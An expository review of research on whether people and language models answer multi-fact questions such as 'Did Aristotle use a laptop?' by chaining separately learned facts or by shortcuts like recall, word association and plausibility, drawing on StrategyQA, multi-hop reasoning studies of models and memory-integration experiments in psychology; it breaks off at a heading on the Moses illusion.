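# Do people and language models answer questions that combine unrelated facts by chaining separately learned rules?

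## The question and the competing explanations

People and language models both answer "no" to the question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", although few people have ever read that he didn't. One explanation is that they combine several things they learned separately: when Aristotle lived, when laptops appeared, and the rule that nobody uses something before it exists. *Chaining* means producing an answer by deriving an intermediate result from one learned item and using it with another. The simplest items are *atomic facts*, single learned statements that link two things, such as a person and a year of death.

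A person or a model might instead answer without chaining rules, by remembering the answer, going by which words tend to occur together, or sensing that a Greek philosopher and a computer do not belong in the same scene. Any route to the right answer that skips the intermediate step is a *shortcut*. A single correct answer almost never shows whether a shortcut or a chain produced it, but experiments can, because the two fail on different questions.

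### Where the question comes from

Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) use the example in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* to introduce StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes/no questions that take several steps to answer but don't state those steps. They contrast the example with "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?", which has the same answer for the same reasons but spells out the comparison. As a rule of thumb, they call a question explicit if someone can write down the steps using only the question's own words, and implicit if the steps need new words, as the example needs "alive" and "invented".

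To get such questions, Geva and colleagues gave each crowd worker a Wikipedia term (such as silk), a short description of it and a target answer. The worker wrote a question with that answer and listed the facts behind it. The researchers didn't show workers a longer passage, because people who write from a passage reuse its words, and a solver can then match words instead of reasoning. Other workers broke each question into steps and looked for Wikipedia paragraphs that answered them. The researchers also tested every new question on language models. They rejected it if four of five fixed models got it right, or if all three models in a second group did, which they kept retraining on the growing collection of questions. This filter removed 3,305 questions, more than it let through. Even so, when two of the researchers checked a sample of 100, they judged only 81% to be both multi-step and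 implicit.

The human score of 87% on StrategyQA comes from its authors, who answered 100 questions with Wikipedia open and the option of revealing the steps. They made 1.25 searches per question on average, and most of their errors came from not finding the evidence. The score therefore describes experts using an encyclopedia rather than ordinary people answering on the spot. Their written explanations matched the annotated steps 86% of the time, but this is limited evidence of chaining because people can justify an answer with steps they didn't use to reach it.

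### Language models in brief

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example "The Eiffel Tower is in", where the most likely next word is "Paris". The model produces whole sentences by adding a word to the text and running again. Most current models are transformers. A transformer turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer brings in information from other words in the text and transforms the result using what the model has stored. The layers run in a fixed order, so a result that appears in one layer is available only to later layers.

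*Pretraining* is the long first phase of training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts words well across an enormous body of text. Nearly everything a model has stored about Aristotle comes from pretraining. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples to fit the model to a task or teach it something new. A trained model can answer a question immediately, with any reasoning happening inside its layers (*latent reasoning*), or it can first write out intermediate steps (a *chain of thought*).

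The models of 2021 did badly on StrategyQA. Geva and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on related question sets and then on StrategyQA itself. Their abstract reports about 66% accuracy for the best model. In the detailed results, a model given only the question scored 63.6%, compared with 53.9% for always answering "no". Giving the model the right Wikipedia paragraphs raised its score to 70.7%, still well below the human score.

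Two years later, *Rethinking with Retrieval* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2023) reported that GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, scored 58% when it answered directly, 66% with a chain of thought, and 78% with a method that sampled several chains and checked them against Wikipedia. Much smaller models now do as well or better on questions like the Aristotle one without writing any steps. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five of these models whether statements about historical events contained anachronisms, and the models scored between 73% and 87%. Writing out steps first added about one point on average, which fits the finding in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) that written steps help mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. Cox and colleagues could also predict a model's final answer almost perfectly from its internal state before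 it had written any steps. A written argument about dates therefore does not prove that the dates produced the answer, since whatever process did produce it had largely taken place inside the model's layers before the writing began.

### Two ways of combining facts

The full chain for the laptop question starts with two dates that He and colleagues use: Aristotle died in 322 BC, and the first laptop, the Epson HX-20, dates from 1980. A person can use a thing only if it exists at some point in that person's life. Aristotle died some 2,300 years before the first laptop, so he could not have used one, and the answer is no.

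The rule in this chain can only establish a "no". Overlapping dates show that a person could have used a laptop, but many people alive since 1980 never have. A faulty chain from He and colleagues says that Aristotle died in 2000 and the laptop was invented in 1980, and concludes that he used one. The date of his death is wrong, and the conclusion wouldn't follow even if it were right. Another of their sample chains dates the first laptop to 2000 but still reaches the correct "no", because Aristotle died about twenty-three centuries before either 1980 or 2000.

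In StrategyQA's terms, the laptop question needs two retrievals and then an operation on their results. The retrievals are independent, since the question names both things to look up and one can find out when laptops appeared without knowing when Aristotle died. Engineers who build systems that search documents before answering call this parallel retrieval. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) gives the example of asking whether London or New York has the larger population.

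"What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" has a different shape. Write e for Dallas, r1 for the relation that takes a city to its state, and r2 for the relation that takes a state to its capital. The answer is then

r2(r1(e)) = r2(Texas) = Austin.

Each retrieval is a *hop*, and this is a two-hop question in the strict sense because the second hop takes the result of the first as its input. Texas, which the question never names, is the *bridge entity*. *Regime-Conditional Retrieval* (2026) distinguishes such questions from comparisons by their wording. A question about which of two people was born earlier names both of them, whereas a question about the nationality of a film's director identifies the director only by description, so a search for the nationality cannot start until the director's name is known. In the same notation, the laptop question is c(r1(e1), r2(e2)), where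 r1 now gives a person's year of death, r2 gives an object's year of invention, and c compares the two.

Many real questions mix the shapes. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) includes a type of question that takes two sequential lookups and then a comparison, such as whether the director of *La La Land* or the director of *Tenet* was born first. StrategyQA has a question about whether the 40th president of the United States forwarded lolcats to his friends, which requires identifying him as Ronald Reagan before considering any dates.

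The distinction between side-by-side and sequential lookups matters most for models. Side-by-side lookups can happen in the same layers, but sequential lookups work only if the bridge entity appears early enough for later layers to use it and the second fact is stored where those layers can reach it. A model could therefore be good at anachronism questions but poor at sequential ones like the Dallas questions. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that GPT-4 got only 9.7% of two-hop (sequential) questions right without written steps, while newer models manage two and even three hops.

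### Explanations other than chaining

The simplest explanation of a present-day language model's laptop answer is that the model remembers it. Geva and colleagues put the question in their title, and He and colleagues printed it with the dates, the reasoning and the final "no". A model pretrained on research papers since then has probably seen all of this. It need not remember the exact wording, since a model that has read that Plato had no telephone needs only a small substitution. Recall does seem to be detectable inside a model. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2022) found that when GPT-2 completes a memorised idiom or fact, the right word first climbs the ranking of candidates and then, once near the top, gains probability quickly. With facts it has not memorised, the rise is gradual. But the method needs endings that can't be guessed, and the answer to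 a yes/no question is easy to guess.

Word association needs even less. A question that pairs a historical figure with a modern device usually has the answer "no", whoever the figure is. For the Dallas question, "Austin" often appears near "Dallas" in text, so a model that picks the city most strongly tied to "Dallas" and "capital" can skip Texas entirely. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which may well have appeared near her name many times in text that doesn't mention the Olympics. It is also a fair guess for any question about Olympic hosts. Association is hard to rule out because a model can combine the associations of every word in the question,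 and on most natural question sets that alone will beat chance. RoBERTa's ten-point lead over constant "no" on StrategyQA could come from knowledge, association or both. The filter removed questions that were easy for the RoBERTa models on the panel, but larger models have learned many more associations than those did.

For people, perhaps the most natural competing explanation is that they judge plausibility. Many who answer "no" at once would struggle to give either date. They picture an ancient man in a robe and an electronic object, and the two clash. In a *PNAS Nexus* study, Lampinen and colleagues kept the logical form of problems fixed while changing the content. They found that people and models generally reason more accurately when the content is believable. Believability therefore affects answers even on tasks where only the logic should count.

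Plausibility and chaining can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a person retrieves "ancient" for Aristotle and "recent" for laptops, and answers "no" because ancient people died before recent things appeared. That person is chaining, using eras instead of years. The rival explanation is that the person only senses that Aristotle and laptops fit poorly together, without ordering them in time. The question "Could the designer of the first laptop have read Aristotle?" helps separate the two explanations, because it pairs the same man and object but the order of events now favours a yes. Questions with close dates also help. A late twentieth-century president and an internet joke do not clash the way a philosopher and a laptop do, so the Reagan question requires a finer distinction than a feeling of mismatch provides.

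The last competing explanation is that the system has learned a general rule, but one without separate parts. A model trained on text that mentions many cities with the capitals of their states could learn "capital of the state containing" as one relation that links Dallas directly to Austin. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found good evidence that something like this happens. They gave Llama 3, an open model from Meta, tasks of the form r2(r1(e)) and decoded its internal state layer by layer to see whether the intermediate item appeared before a correct answer. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared clearly before the Spanish word. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, it produced correct years with no detectable trace of the director.

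In 82% of examples, the signal for the intermediate item was either very weak or strong. It tended to be weak in tasks where adding a single fixed shift to the model's numbers for the starting item gives a result close to the answer. The equivalent for the laptop question would be a single learned relation, "could have used", between kinds of people and kinds of objects, with no dates in between. The same model can handle questions that look alike in different ways. Accuracy was only weakly related to the route the model took, so its score can't be used to tell which one it used.

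### Four conditions for chaining

Behaviour that fits a rule does not prove that the rule produced it. In Budding's example, a program sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, and its answers may fit a rule about pointy and floppy ears just as well as a rule about the shape of pupils. Four conditions together justify the claim that a person or model has answered by chaining.

*The system knows each component separately.* Here, a system knows a fact if it correctly answers a direct question about it, such as when Aristotle died or which state Dallas is in. Yang and colleagues count a two-hop answer only where the model has passed this check. Without this check, a system may fail just because it doesn't know one of the facts, or succeed without knowing the separate facts it would need to chain.

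*The answer depends on every component.* Many questions that seem to need two facts need only one. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) examined HotpotQA, a widely used set of supposedly two-hop questions. Of 100 that contained a bridge entity, only 27 required more than one hop, and 26 were solvable from part of the question alone. Graduate students could answer such questions with one hop, as models could. A direct check changes one component and leaves the rest alone. If Aristotle had died in 2000, a system that chains should no longer have grounds to answer "no", while one that relies on the mismatch between philosophers and electronics should still answer "no".

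*The system forms the intermediate result and uses it.* For Dallas the intermediate result is Texas; for the laptop question it is the two dates, or at least the two eras. A system that learned the combined relation as one unit fails this condition. Finding the intermediate result inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it, as Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge, so testing for use requires an intervention. Budding draws on the philosopher Martin Davies, who asked in 1990 when a system can be credited with a rule that nobody wrote into it. His main requirement is that one internal component accounts for all the answers that share a pattern. If the system uses a single stored date for every answer about Aristotle and machines, altering that date should disturb the answers about laptops, telephones and typewriters together, whereas altering one separately memorised pairing would leave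 the others unchanged. Nobody can overwrite a single date in a person's memory, so the evidence on this condition is less direct for people.

*The ability extends to components never combined before.* This rules out the remembered answer only if "never combined" is taken strictly. A model that has never seen Dallas and Austin in the same passage may have seen hundreds of other cities with their state capitals, and can extend the pattern to Dallas without using the fact that Dallas is in Texas. The best test uses isolated facts, which the learner has never seen in an example that combines them with anything else. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used invented facts, stating in one document that a fictional person is married to another, and in a separate document that the spouse comes from a certain city, so that only the spouse connects the first person to the city.

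## Experiments on people who learn related facts separately

Psychologists who study how people combine facts usually teach them new ones, because they can't know exactly what each person has already read. The standard method is the *associative inference* task. People learn that A goes with B, later learn that B goes with C, and then have to link A to C, although they have never seen the two together. B is the bridge entity, as Texas is between Dallas and Austin.

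### The task and its controls

In *Learning-related representational changes reveal dissociable integration and separation signatures* (2015), Schlichting, Mumford and Preston taught twelve sets of this kind to 26 young adults. The items were computer-drawn objects that resembled nothing in the real world, so participants couldn't rely on earlier associations to answer. Each pair appeared on a screen twelve times, for three and a half seconds each time, and participants tried to remember it by making up a picture or a story. The researchers didn't tell them that the pairs overlapped until after the learning phase and a brain scan. They then gave a surprise test in which participants saw one object and chose which of two others went with it.

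In the test, the wrong option always came from another set that participants had studied in the same way, so choosing the more familiar object didn't help. All the A–C questions came before the A–B and B–C questions, so nobody could relearn a pair during the test and then use it. Participants got 90.4% of the A–C questions right, compared with 95.8% for A–B and 97.4% for B–C. Guessing would give 50%. Individual A–C scores ranged from 58% to 100%, even though everyone in the analysis remembered more than 80% of the pairs they had studied.

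People also manage the task after seeing each pair once. Shing, Finke and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating across memory episodes*, gave it to children aged 9–10, teenagers aged 12–13 and young adults, using pictures of objects and faces. They added control pairs that did not overlap with any others, and they counted an A–C answer only if the participant also got both A–B and B–C right. Accuracy was 80% on the inferences and 84% on the control pairs, so people lose little accuracy when they join two facts they know. However, the check on what they knew was loose, because each question had two options and a participant who had forgotten a pair would still get it right half the time.

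An answer reached by chaining should also depend on every link. In *EPS mid-career prize 2018*, Binte Mohd Ikhsan, Bisby and colleagues (2020) built longer sets that paired an object with a place, the place with a famous person, and the person with an animal (A–B, B–C, C–D). For each set, they multiplied a participant's score on A–B by the score on B–C, which gives a high number only if the person remembered both. This product predicted success on A–C, with weak but statistically reliable correlations that averaged 0.10 in one experiment and 0.19 in another. Memory for C–D, which isn't needed to infer A–C, had almost exactly zero correlation with success. People also did worse on A–D, which needs three links, than on A–C or B–D, which need two, as we would expect if each extra link is another chance to fail. For example, someone who retrieves each link independently 80% of the time will retrieve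 every link of a two-link chain 64% of the time and of a three-link chain 51% of the time.

### Joining at the test or merging during learning

None of this establishes when people combine the facts. A review by Singh and Schapiro (2026), *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, describes two kinds of account. On retrieval-based accounts, people store A–B and B–C as separate memories and combine them when a question requires it. On encoding-based accounts, people link A to C while learning. In one version, seeing B with C reminds the learner of A, and the learner then stores all three together.

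Someone who joins separate memories at the test is chaining when they answer. Someone who already has a merged memory doesn't need to chain then and is much closer to remembering the answer, although they may have chained earlier, while forming the memory. Both accounts predict that performance on A–C will depend on memory for A–B and B–C. This holds for merging too because a learner who has forgotten A–B by the time B–C appears has nothing to merge with B–C.

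One of Binte Mohd Ikhsan and colleagues' results gives some support to separate storage. Remembering A–B did not make people more likely to remember B–C from the same set, as it should have if they had merged the whole set into one memory. In the second experiment, remembering one pair was even associated with slightly worse memory for the others. The researchers suggest that people store the pairs separately enough to recall each alone, and that the A–C question makes activity spread from A through B to C.

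Response times also suggest extra work at the test. In the first of four rounds, Shing and colleagues' participants took 3.9 seconds to make a correct inference and 2.5 seconds to recognise a control pair. By the last round, the times were 2.9 and 2.4 seconds. A second retrieval would explain the delay. The gap may have shrunk because participants, who knew that inference questions were coming, began to merge pairs as they studied them, or because they became faster at chaining. On average, children took 1.4 seconds longer on inferences than on control pairs, compared with 0.5 seconds for teenagers and 0.7 for adults. Shing and colleagues think children may rely more on joining pairs at the test, but acknowledge that children may just find the inference harder.

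Liu, Johansson and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of episodic context on memory integration*, tried to separate the accounts by changing what people saw during the test. Participants studied word–picture pairs, each shown over a background photograph. For half of the overlapping pairs, A–B and B–C had the same photograph. If seeing a familiar background while studying B–C brings A–B to mind and helps people merge the two, it should improve A–C answers even when the photograph is absent from the test. In the first experiment, 56 people took the test against a black screen, and the shared background made no detectable difference. In the second, 54 people saw the photograph again during the test, and they were about 12 percentage points more accurate on pairs that had shared a background than on pairs that had not.

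Liu and colleagues conclude that the photograph helped people find both memories and combine them during the test. That is plausible, but the photograph also let people link the pictures without using B. When pairs shared a photograph but no word, participants still linked their pictures about 59% of the time, no worse than for overlapping pairs with different backgrounds. The comparison between the experiments also gives the conclusion only limited support, because the pattern of response times differed significantly between them but the pattern of accuracy did not.

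### Brain evidence

Many of the brain studies concern the hippocampus, a structure that people need to form new memories of events. According to Singh and Schapiro, damage to it typically leaves memory for the studied pairs intact but impairs inferences from them, in people and in rodents. Knowing both facts is therefore not enough. The hippocampus also contributes to the inference, perhaps by joining the memories at the test or by merging them beforehand.

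Schlichting and colleagues looked directly for merged memories. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, to record the pattern of activity each object produced before and after learning. If people merge A–B with B–C, the patterns for A and C should become more alike. For half of the sets, participants saw every A–B presentation before any B–C presentation, and for the other half the two alternated.

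At the back of the hippocampus, A and C became less alike after learning in either order. At the front, they became more alike when people had learned A–B thoroughly first, although this increase was not statistically significant on the left side. They became less alike there when the pairs had alternated. The same brain thus seems to keep both merged and separate versions of the same material. People were about equally accurate on A–C after either order so, as with Llama 3, we can't tell from accuracy alone how they reached the answer.

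Even the brain patterns can be explained in two ways. A and C may evoke similar patterns after learning because a single memory contains both, or because each automatically brings B to mind. Schlichting and colleagues acknowledge this, and Singh and Schapiro add that fMRI can't cleanly separate the two explanations, since activity that spreads rapidly between separate memories can look like one merged memory.

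Singh and Schapiro propose using the order of study instead. In their model of the hippocampus, one pathway gradually merges related pairs, but only if A–B and B–C alternate. Keeping the pairs separate and merging them by being reminded of A both work whether the pairs alternate or are studied in blocks. They cite a series of behavioural experiments in which signs of merging appeared only after alternating study. Schlichting and colleagues saw the opposite at the front of the hippocampus, where blocked study favoured merging. The two results are compatible if people can merge in more than one way, and Singh and Schapiro think people probably use all of these strategies under different conditions.

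The best evidence that people chain at the moment of choice comes from Barron, Reeve and colleagues (2020), in *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice*. On the first day, 22 people learned which of four coloured patterns followed each of 80 sounds. On the second day, they learned that two of the patterns usually led to a coin worth 20 pence and that the other two led to a worthless woodchip. On the third day, they lay in a scanner, heard the sounds alone and indicated whether they wanted to visit the box that held the coins or woodchips. They had never heard the sounds together with a coin or a woodchip. Because two patterns led to each outcome, the researchers could distinguish brain activity for the intermediate pattern from activity for the outcome it predicted.

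Hippocampal activity during a sound resembled the activity for the coloured pattern that had followed that sound on the first day, but only when participants chose correctly. The researchers found no trace of the outcome in the hippocampus at that moment, but did find it in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and in the midbrain. Chaining predicts roughly this pattern, in which the intermediate item is active while the person decides, and only when the decision is right. The results do not entirely rule out merging, because Barron and colleagues accept that the outcome signal outside the hippocampus might draw on links that people had formed earlier.

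Barron and colleagues also trained 24 mice on a simpler version, in which a tone preceded a pattern of lights and the lights preceded either sugar solution or plain water. When the mice later heard the tones alone, they spent more time near the dispenser after the tone linked to sugar. This preference disappeared on the half of trials in which the researchers used laser light to silence part of the hippocampus. The laser had no such effect on mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein needed for silencing. Silencing also didn't affect how mice responded to the lights, which they had directly experienced with sugar. This part of the hippocampus is therefore necessary for the two-link inference but not for the one-link memory. However, the laser shut down the whole region, so the experiment can't show that the memory of the lights specifically produced the choice.

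Electrodes in the mice showed that during a tone, cells that responded to the matching lights tended to fire a fraction of a second after cells that responded to the tone, in the order in which the mice had first experienced them. While the mice rested between trials, cells for the tone and cells for the sugar increasingly fired together in short bursts over eight days of recording, including bursts in which none of the recorded cells for the lights took part. A direct link from tone to sugar seems to have formed between trials, without any new experience of the two together. A mouse, and perhaps a person, could therefore start by chaining and later have a shortcut available for the same question.

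The schedule may have influenced the result. Barron and colleagues point out that teaching each stage on a separate day makes the memories less likely to overlap. In many studies of people, the whole task takes place in one day, and memories could well merge more often in those studies.

### Deriving real facts from separate texts

Patricia Bauer, a developmental psychologist at Emory University, has studied the same ability with true facts, which her group calls *self-derivation through integration*. Bauer and San Souci (2010), in *Going Beyond the Facts*, read short illustrated stories to 15 four-year-olds and 15 six-year-olds. In one story, the children heard that dolphins live in groups called pods. In another, about 15 minutes later, they heard that dolphins communicate by clicking and squeaking. The experimenter then asked, "How does a pod talk?" As a control, each child also answered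 questions on two topics after hearing only one of the two stories for each. Children who failed to produce an answer were then given three options to choose from.

In a second experiment, a group of four-year-olds got extra exposure to the individual facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Group | Produced the answer, both facts heard | Produced the answer, one fact heard | Produced or picked it, both facts heard | Produced or picked it, one fact heard |
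|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year-olds | 67 | 17 | 93 | 63 |
| Four-year-olds | 13 | 0 | 67 | 33 |
| Four-year-olds, extra exposure | 33 | 3 | 87 | 53 |

The open questions are a better test than the multiple-choice ones. Six-year-olds rarely produced the answer unless they had heard both facts, so most of them were not guessing or recalling something they had learned at home. The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret because six-year-olds got 63% right after hearing only one of the facts. A child who has just heard about clicking and squeaking may choose the option that mentions them because it sounds familiar. The groups are also very small, and the 13% for four-year-olds is only two children.

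Part of the age difference comes from memory. The six-year-olds who produced the answer were also likely to recall both separate facts, and the four-year-olds did better with extra exposure. But children can remember both facts and still fail to connect them. *Constructing Knowledge*, a summary by Bauer's Memory at Emory Lab, reports that children do better when told that the stories could help with the question, and when both stories have the same main character.

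The timing of the hint also matters. In experiments with four- and six-year-olds, hints just before the test improved performance, but hints between the two stories did not. Hints between the stories should have helped if children normally combined the facts while hearing the second story, so the result suggests that they combine them when they are asked a question that requires both.

Adults often fail to combine facts they learned separately. The Memory at Emory Lab reports that college students succeeded 50% of the time and six-year-olds 63%. These figures don't show that children are better at it, because the students had read long lists of facts while the children had listened to a few stories. A week later, the students remembered 42% of the new information and the children 60%.

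The laboratory also recorded students' brain responses to facts they could have derived. The response to the first presentation fell between those for new and well-known facts, and the response to the second resembled that for well-known facts. A fact that someone has worked out once can therefore quickly become an ordinary memory, which they may later recall without deriving it again.

*Neural substrates of knowledge integration* (Zhang, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mild electrical stimulation of the brain would help adults combine facts they had learned separately. Some participants first received 20 minutes of real stimulation, and the rest received a sham version that felt the same. They then read 30 pairs of facts, such as "Cyanide is found in pips" and "Apple seeds are called pips", which together imply that apple seeds contain cyanide. The facts appeared one word at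 a time, with two to four other facts between the members of a pair. After a break of five to ten minutes, participants completed 30 sentences aloud.

In the first experiment, with 53 people, the electrodes targeted the left angular gyrus, which helps bind information together. The stimulated group derived an average of 15.0 of the 30 facts, and the sham group 12.4. The second experiment, with 51 people, targeted an area of the left prefrontal cortex that helps select relevant meanings. The stimulated group averaged 15.6 and the sham group 14.4. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, each group had only about 25 people and scores varied widely, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit, and these areas may still play a part.

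Differences between individuals were much larger. Scores correlated with estimated IQ, at 0.63 in the first experiment and 0.51 in the second. In the first, people who had noticed that some of the facts were related derived 16.3 on average, and those who hadn't derived 11.5. Noticing may help people connect facts, but the researchers asked about it only after the test, so the test questions may have drawn some participants' attention to the connections.

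These scores measure chaining less cleanly than the results from invented objects. Zhang and colleagues included questions for which participants had forgotten one or both facts, so some failures must be simple forgetting. Participants also said they had already known roughly a fifth to a quarter of the individual facts. *Delta-modulated cortical alpha oscillations support new knowledge generation through memory integration*, an earlier study of brain rhythms that used the same 30 pairs, relied on a check that adults need to read both facts to derive the third. One pair failed because people did equally well without reading both facts, and the researchers dropped it from their analysis.

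### How the tasks compare with everyday questions

The pods question has the same structure as the Dallas question. One fact links pods to dolphins, another links dolphins to clicking, and the question mentions neither dolphins nor clicking. Participants learned the two facts at different times and nobody stated the combination, so the tasks come close to the strict test of joining isolated facts. They show that people can combine facts learned this way, including most six-year-olds in Bauer and San Souci's small sample.

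The laptop question requires comparing dates and applying a general rule, and these tasks require neither. In an associative inference task, the only relation is "goes with". Bauer's facts have real meaning, but participants still only have to carry information from one sentence to another. Success on either task is therefore not direct evidence that people apply rules about time.

Finding the right facts is also much easier in the laboratory. Participants usually learned the material within the past hour or few days, and the related facts share a conspicuous item such as "dolphins" or "pips". In many versions, the instructions tell people to look for indirect links, and the correct answer is on the screen. Outside the laboratory, people have to pick the relevant facts from everything they know, but they can often skip this search by judging what seems plausible or accepting a partial match.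 Most of the brain evidence comes from arbitrary pairs. Zhang and colleagues note that meaningful material draws on additional areas of the cortex and depends less on the hippocampus, so the brain may handle questions about Aristotle differently.

Merging, however, is less likely for the laptop question than in these experiments. It happens when a new fact shares something with an old one and so brings it to mind, as a second story about dolphins can remind people of the first. People reading about the first laptop have no reason to think of Aristotle, and they can't link every new invention in advance to every historical figure they know of. People who chain to answer the laptop question must therefore do so after they hear it, unless they have already considered a similar question and remember the result.

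## Experiments on people who answer by plausibility instead of inference

People who hear the laptop question for the first time may know everything they need to chain and still not do it. In *The structure of memory*, Lindsay and Norman (1972) asked readers a similar question, "What was Beethoven's telephone number?" They expected readers to call it nonsense because Beethoven died before the telephone existed. Reaching that reason requires chaining facts, but people also refuse to search their memory for the number of Ernest Hemingway, who could have had a telephone. Lindsay and Norman concluded that people quickly check whether a question is worth a memory search before starting one, but couldn't explain in detail how the check works.

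People may also answer first and find the reason afterward. Lindsay and Norman's other example is "Can pigeons fly airplanes?", to which people say "no" at once and then have to work out why. The eight-year-old daughter of one of them laughed at the question, then thought it might not be so silly, since pigeons and pilots both fly. These anecdotes can't show what happens before people say "no". Psychologists have mostly tried to find that out by timing people's answers.

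### Timing answers to simple sentences

In a sentence-verification experiment, people read statements such as "All canaries are birds" and press a button for true or false as fast as they can. *Semantic Memory Redux*, by Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, describes the model that Collins and Quillian proposed in 1969 to explain the response times. In this model, memory is a network in which "is a" links join each category to the one above it, so Airedale is linked to dog, dog to mammal, and mammal to animal. People store a property only once, at the highest category that has it, so "breathes" is stored with animal and not with each breed of dog. To confirm that Airedales breathe, a person has to chain the links from Airedale through dog and mammal to animal. Each link takes time, so statements that span more links should take longer to confirm.

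Smith, Shoben and Rips proposed a different model in 1974, which Lorch (1976) describes in *The processing of false propositions*. In this model, a concept is a bundle of features. Some define it, as wings define birds, and others are only typical of it, as flying is of birds. A person reading a statement first compares all the features of the two concepts to roughly judge their similarity. If the similarity is above an upper limit, the person immediately says "true", and if it is below a lower limit, "false". If it falls between the limits, the person makes a slower comparison of the defining features alone. The person therefore rejects very dissimilar pairs quickly, without retrieving an intermediate fact.

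Both models were about categories, so applying them to a person and an appliance takes some extrapolation. In the network model, someone answering the laptop question would follow links from Aristotle to ancient Greece and its period, and from the laptop to modern electronics, then compare the two periods. That should take longer than deciding whether Aristotle was Greek. In the feature model, Aristotle and laptops have so little in common that people should answer "no" almost immediately.

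The predictions differ most clearly when "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" is compared with "Did Aristotle use sticky notes?" Laptops and sticky notes first went on sale at about the same time, but sticky notes fit better with Aristotle's life of writing. If people chain rules and recall both dates equally easily, they should take about equally long to answer both questions. If they compare features, they should reject the laptop faster.

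The evidence on false statements favours the feature model, but not decisively. Lorch reviews studies in which people took up to a quarter of a second longer to reject a false statement when its two terms were more closely related. Many of these studies didn't control for how common the words were. Smith, Shoben and Rips ran an experiment that answered most of the criticisms, but they found a difference of only 36 thousandths of a second and reported no test of whether it was reliable.

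Lorch's own experiments suggest that people sometimes use an intermediate fact to say "no". He timed how quickly people rejected statements such as "All skunks are beavers". People were slower when the two animals were more alike, as the feature model predicts. But they were faster when they could more easily recall that both animals belonged to the same immediate category, a fact the feature model doesn't use. They may have retrieved the shared category and inferred that two different members of it can't be the same animal. However, skunks and beavers are similar enough that a first impression would often not settle the question, whereas it may be enough for a question about a philosopher and a laptop.

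The main difficulty with true statements is that people may have learned the combined fact directly. Many people have been told that whales are mammals, so they don't need to infer it. Collins and Quillian found that people took longer to verify statements that involved more links between concepts, but later researchers often didn't find this.

Murphy and colleagues avoided this by inventing the categories. In one experiment, 22 students memorised 16 separate sentences, such as "All HOBNIKs are FACNERs" and "All FACNERs are SUPs". They then judged these sentences and others that followed from two or three of them. The average time for true sentences rose from 3.3 seconds for the memorised sentences (one link) to 5.3 for two links and 6.9 for three, while accuracy fell from 87% to just under 70%. The rise from two to three links is the experiment's best evidence of chaining, because the students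 would have confirmed memorised sentences fastest even without chaining.

The pattern reversed when other students learned the same hierarchy from a tree diagram. They confirmed statements spanning three links over a second faster than shorter-span statements, probably because they remembered which side of the diagram each name was on. In another experiment, students learned the categories from drawings of imaginary bugs, and they too were fastest on statements with the longest spans. All SUPs were rounded, so a student could decide that a HOBNIK was a SUP just by remembering its shape.

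Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can chain through a hierarchy but avoid doing so whenever they have a quicker way to answer. They still expect people to infer answers to questions they have never seen before, such as whether ambulances have rudders. The laptop question is also new to most people, but it involves two familiar concepts they can compare, which the students who memorised nonsense words did not have.

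### Plausibility as an alternative to searching memory

The psychologist Lynne Reder was among the first to show that people vary their strategy for answering questions and don't always start by searching memory, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Factors that Affect Strategy Selection in Question Answering*. Psychologists had assumed that people search memory first and work out an answer only if the search fails. In experiments published in 1987, Reder found that the choice depended on factors such as whether searching had worked on earlier questions, what advice people had received and whether they had just seen parts of the question.

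One alternative is to judge whether a statement is plausible given everything one knows about the topic. In Reder and Ross's *The Effects of Integrated Knowledge on Fact Retrieval and Consistency Judgments* (1981), 33 people memorised facts about fictional characters, such as that James checked a railway timetable, arrived at the station on time and watched the trains from the platform. In some blocks of the test they had to say whether they had studied a particular sentence, and in others whether a sentence was consistent with what they had studied. For example, "James bought a ticket for the train" is consistent with the facts about James, although nobody had told them that he bought one.

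Knowing more about a topic had opposite effects on recognising studied sentences and judging consistency. In the recognition task, when the false sentences were about the same topics as the studied ones, people took longer to reject a false sentence the more facts they had learned about its topic. The number of facts also affected how accurately they recognised the studied sentences. Extra facts made people faster and more accurate at judging consistency. When the false sentences in the recognition task were about unrelated topics, people could pass by accepting any sentence that fitted what they had learned, and extra facts no longer slowed them down. Reder and Ross took this as a sign that people judge plausibility when they can, even if the instructions ask them to recall a specific fact.

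Chaining requires particular facts, but people can judge plausibility from whichever relevant facts come to mind. Someone who has read a great deal about Aristotle might therefore take longer to recall when he died, but less time to sense that his using a laptop is implausible. Connell and Keane (2004) describe judging plausibility as an efficient substitute for retrieval from long-term memory, especially once people have forgotten the exact wording of what they learned. Relying on plausibility usually does no harm in daily life, since people seldom need to distinguish what they were told from what merely follows from it.

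### The Moses illusion

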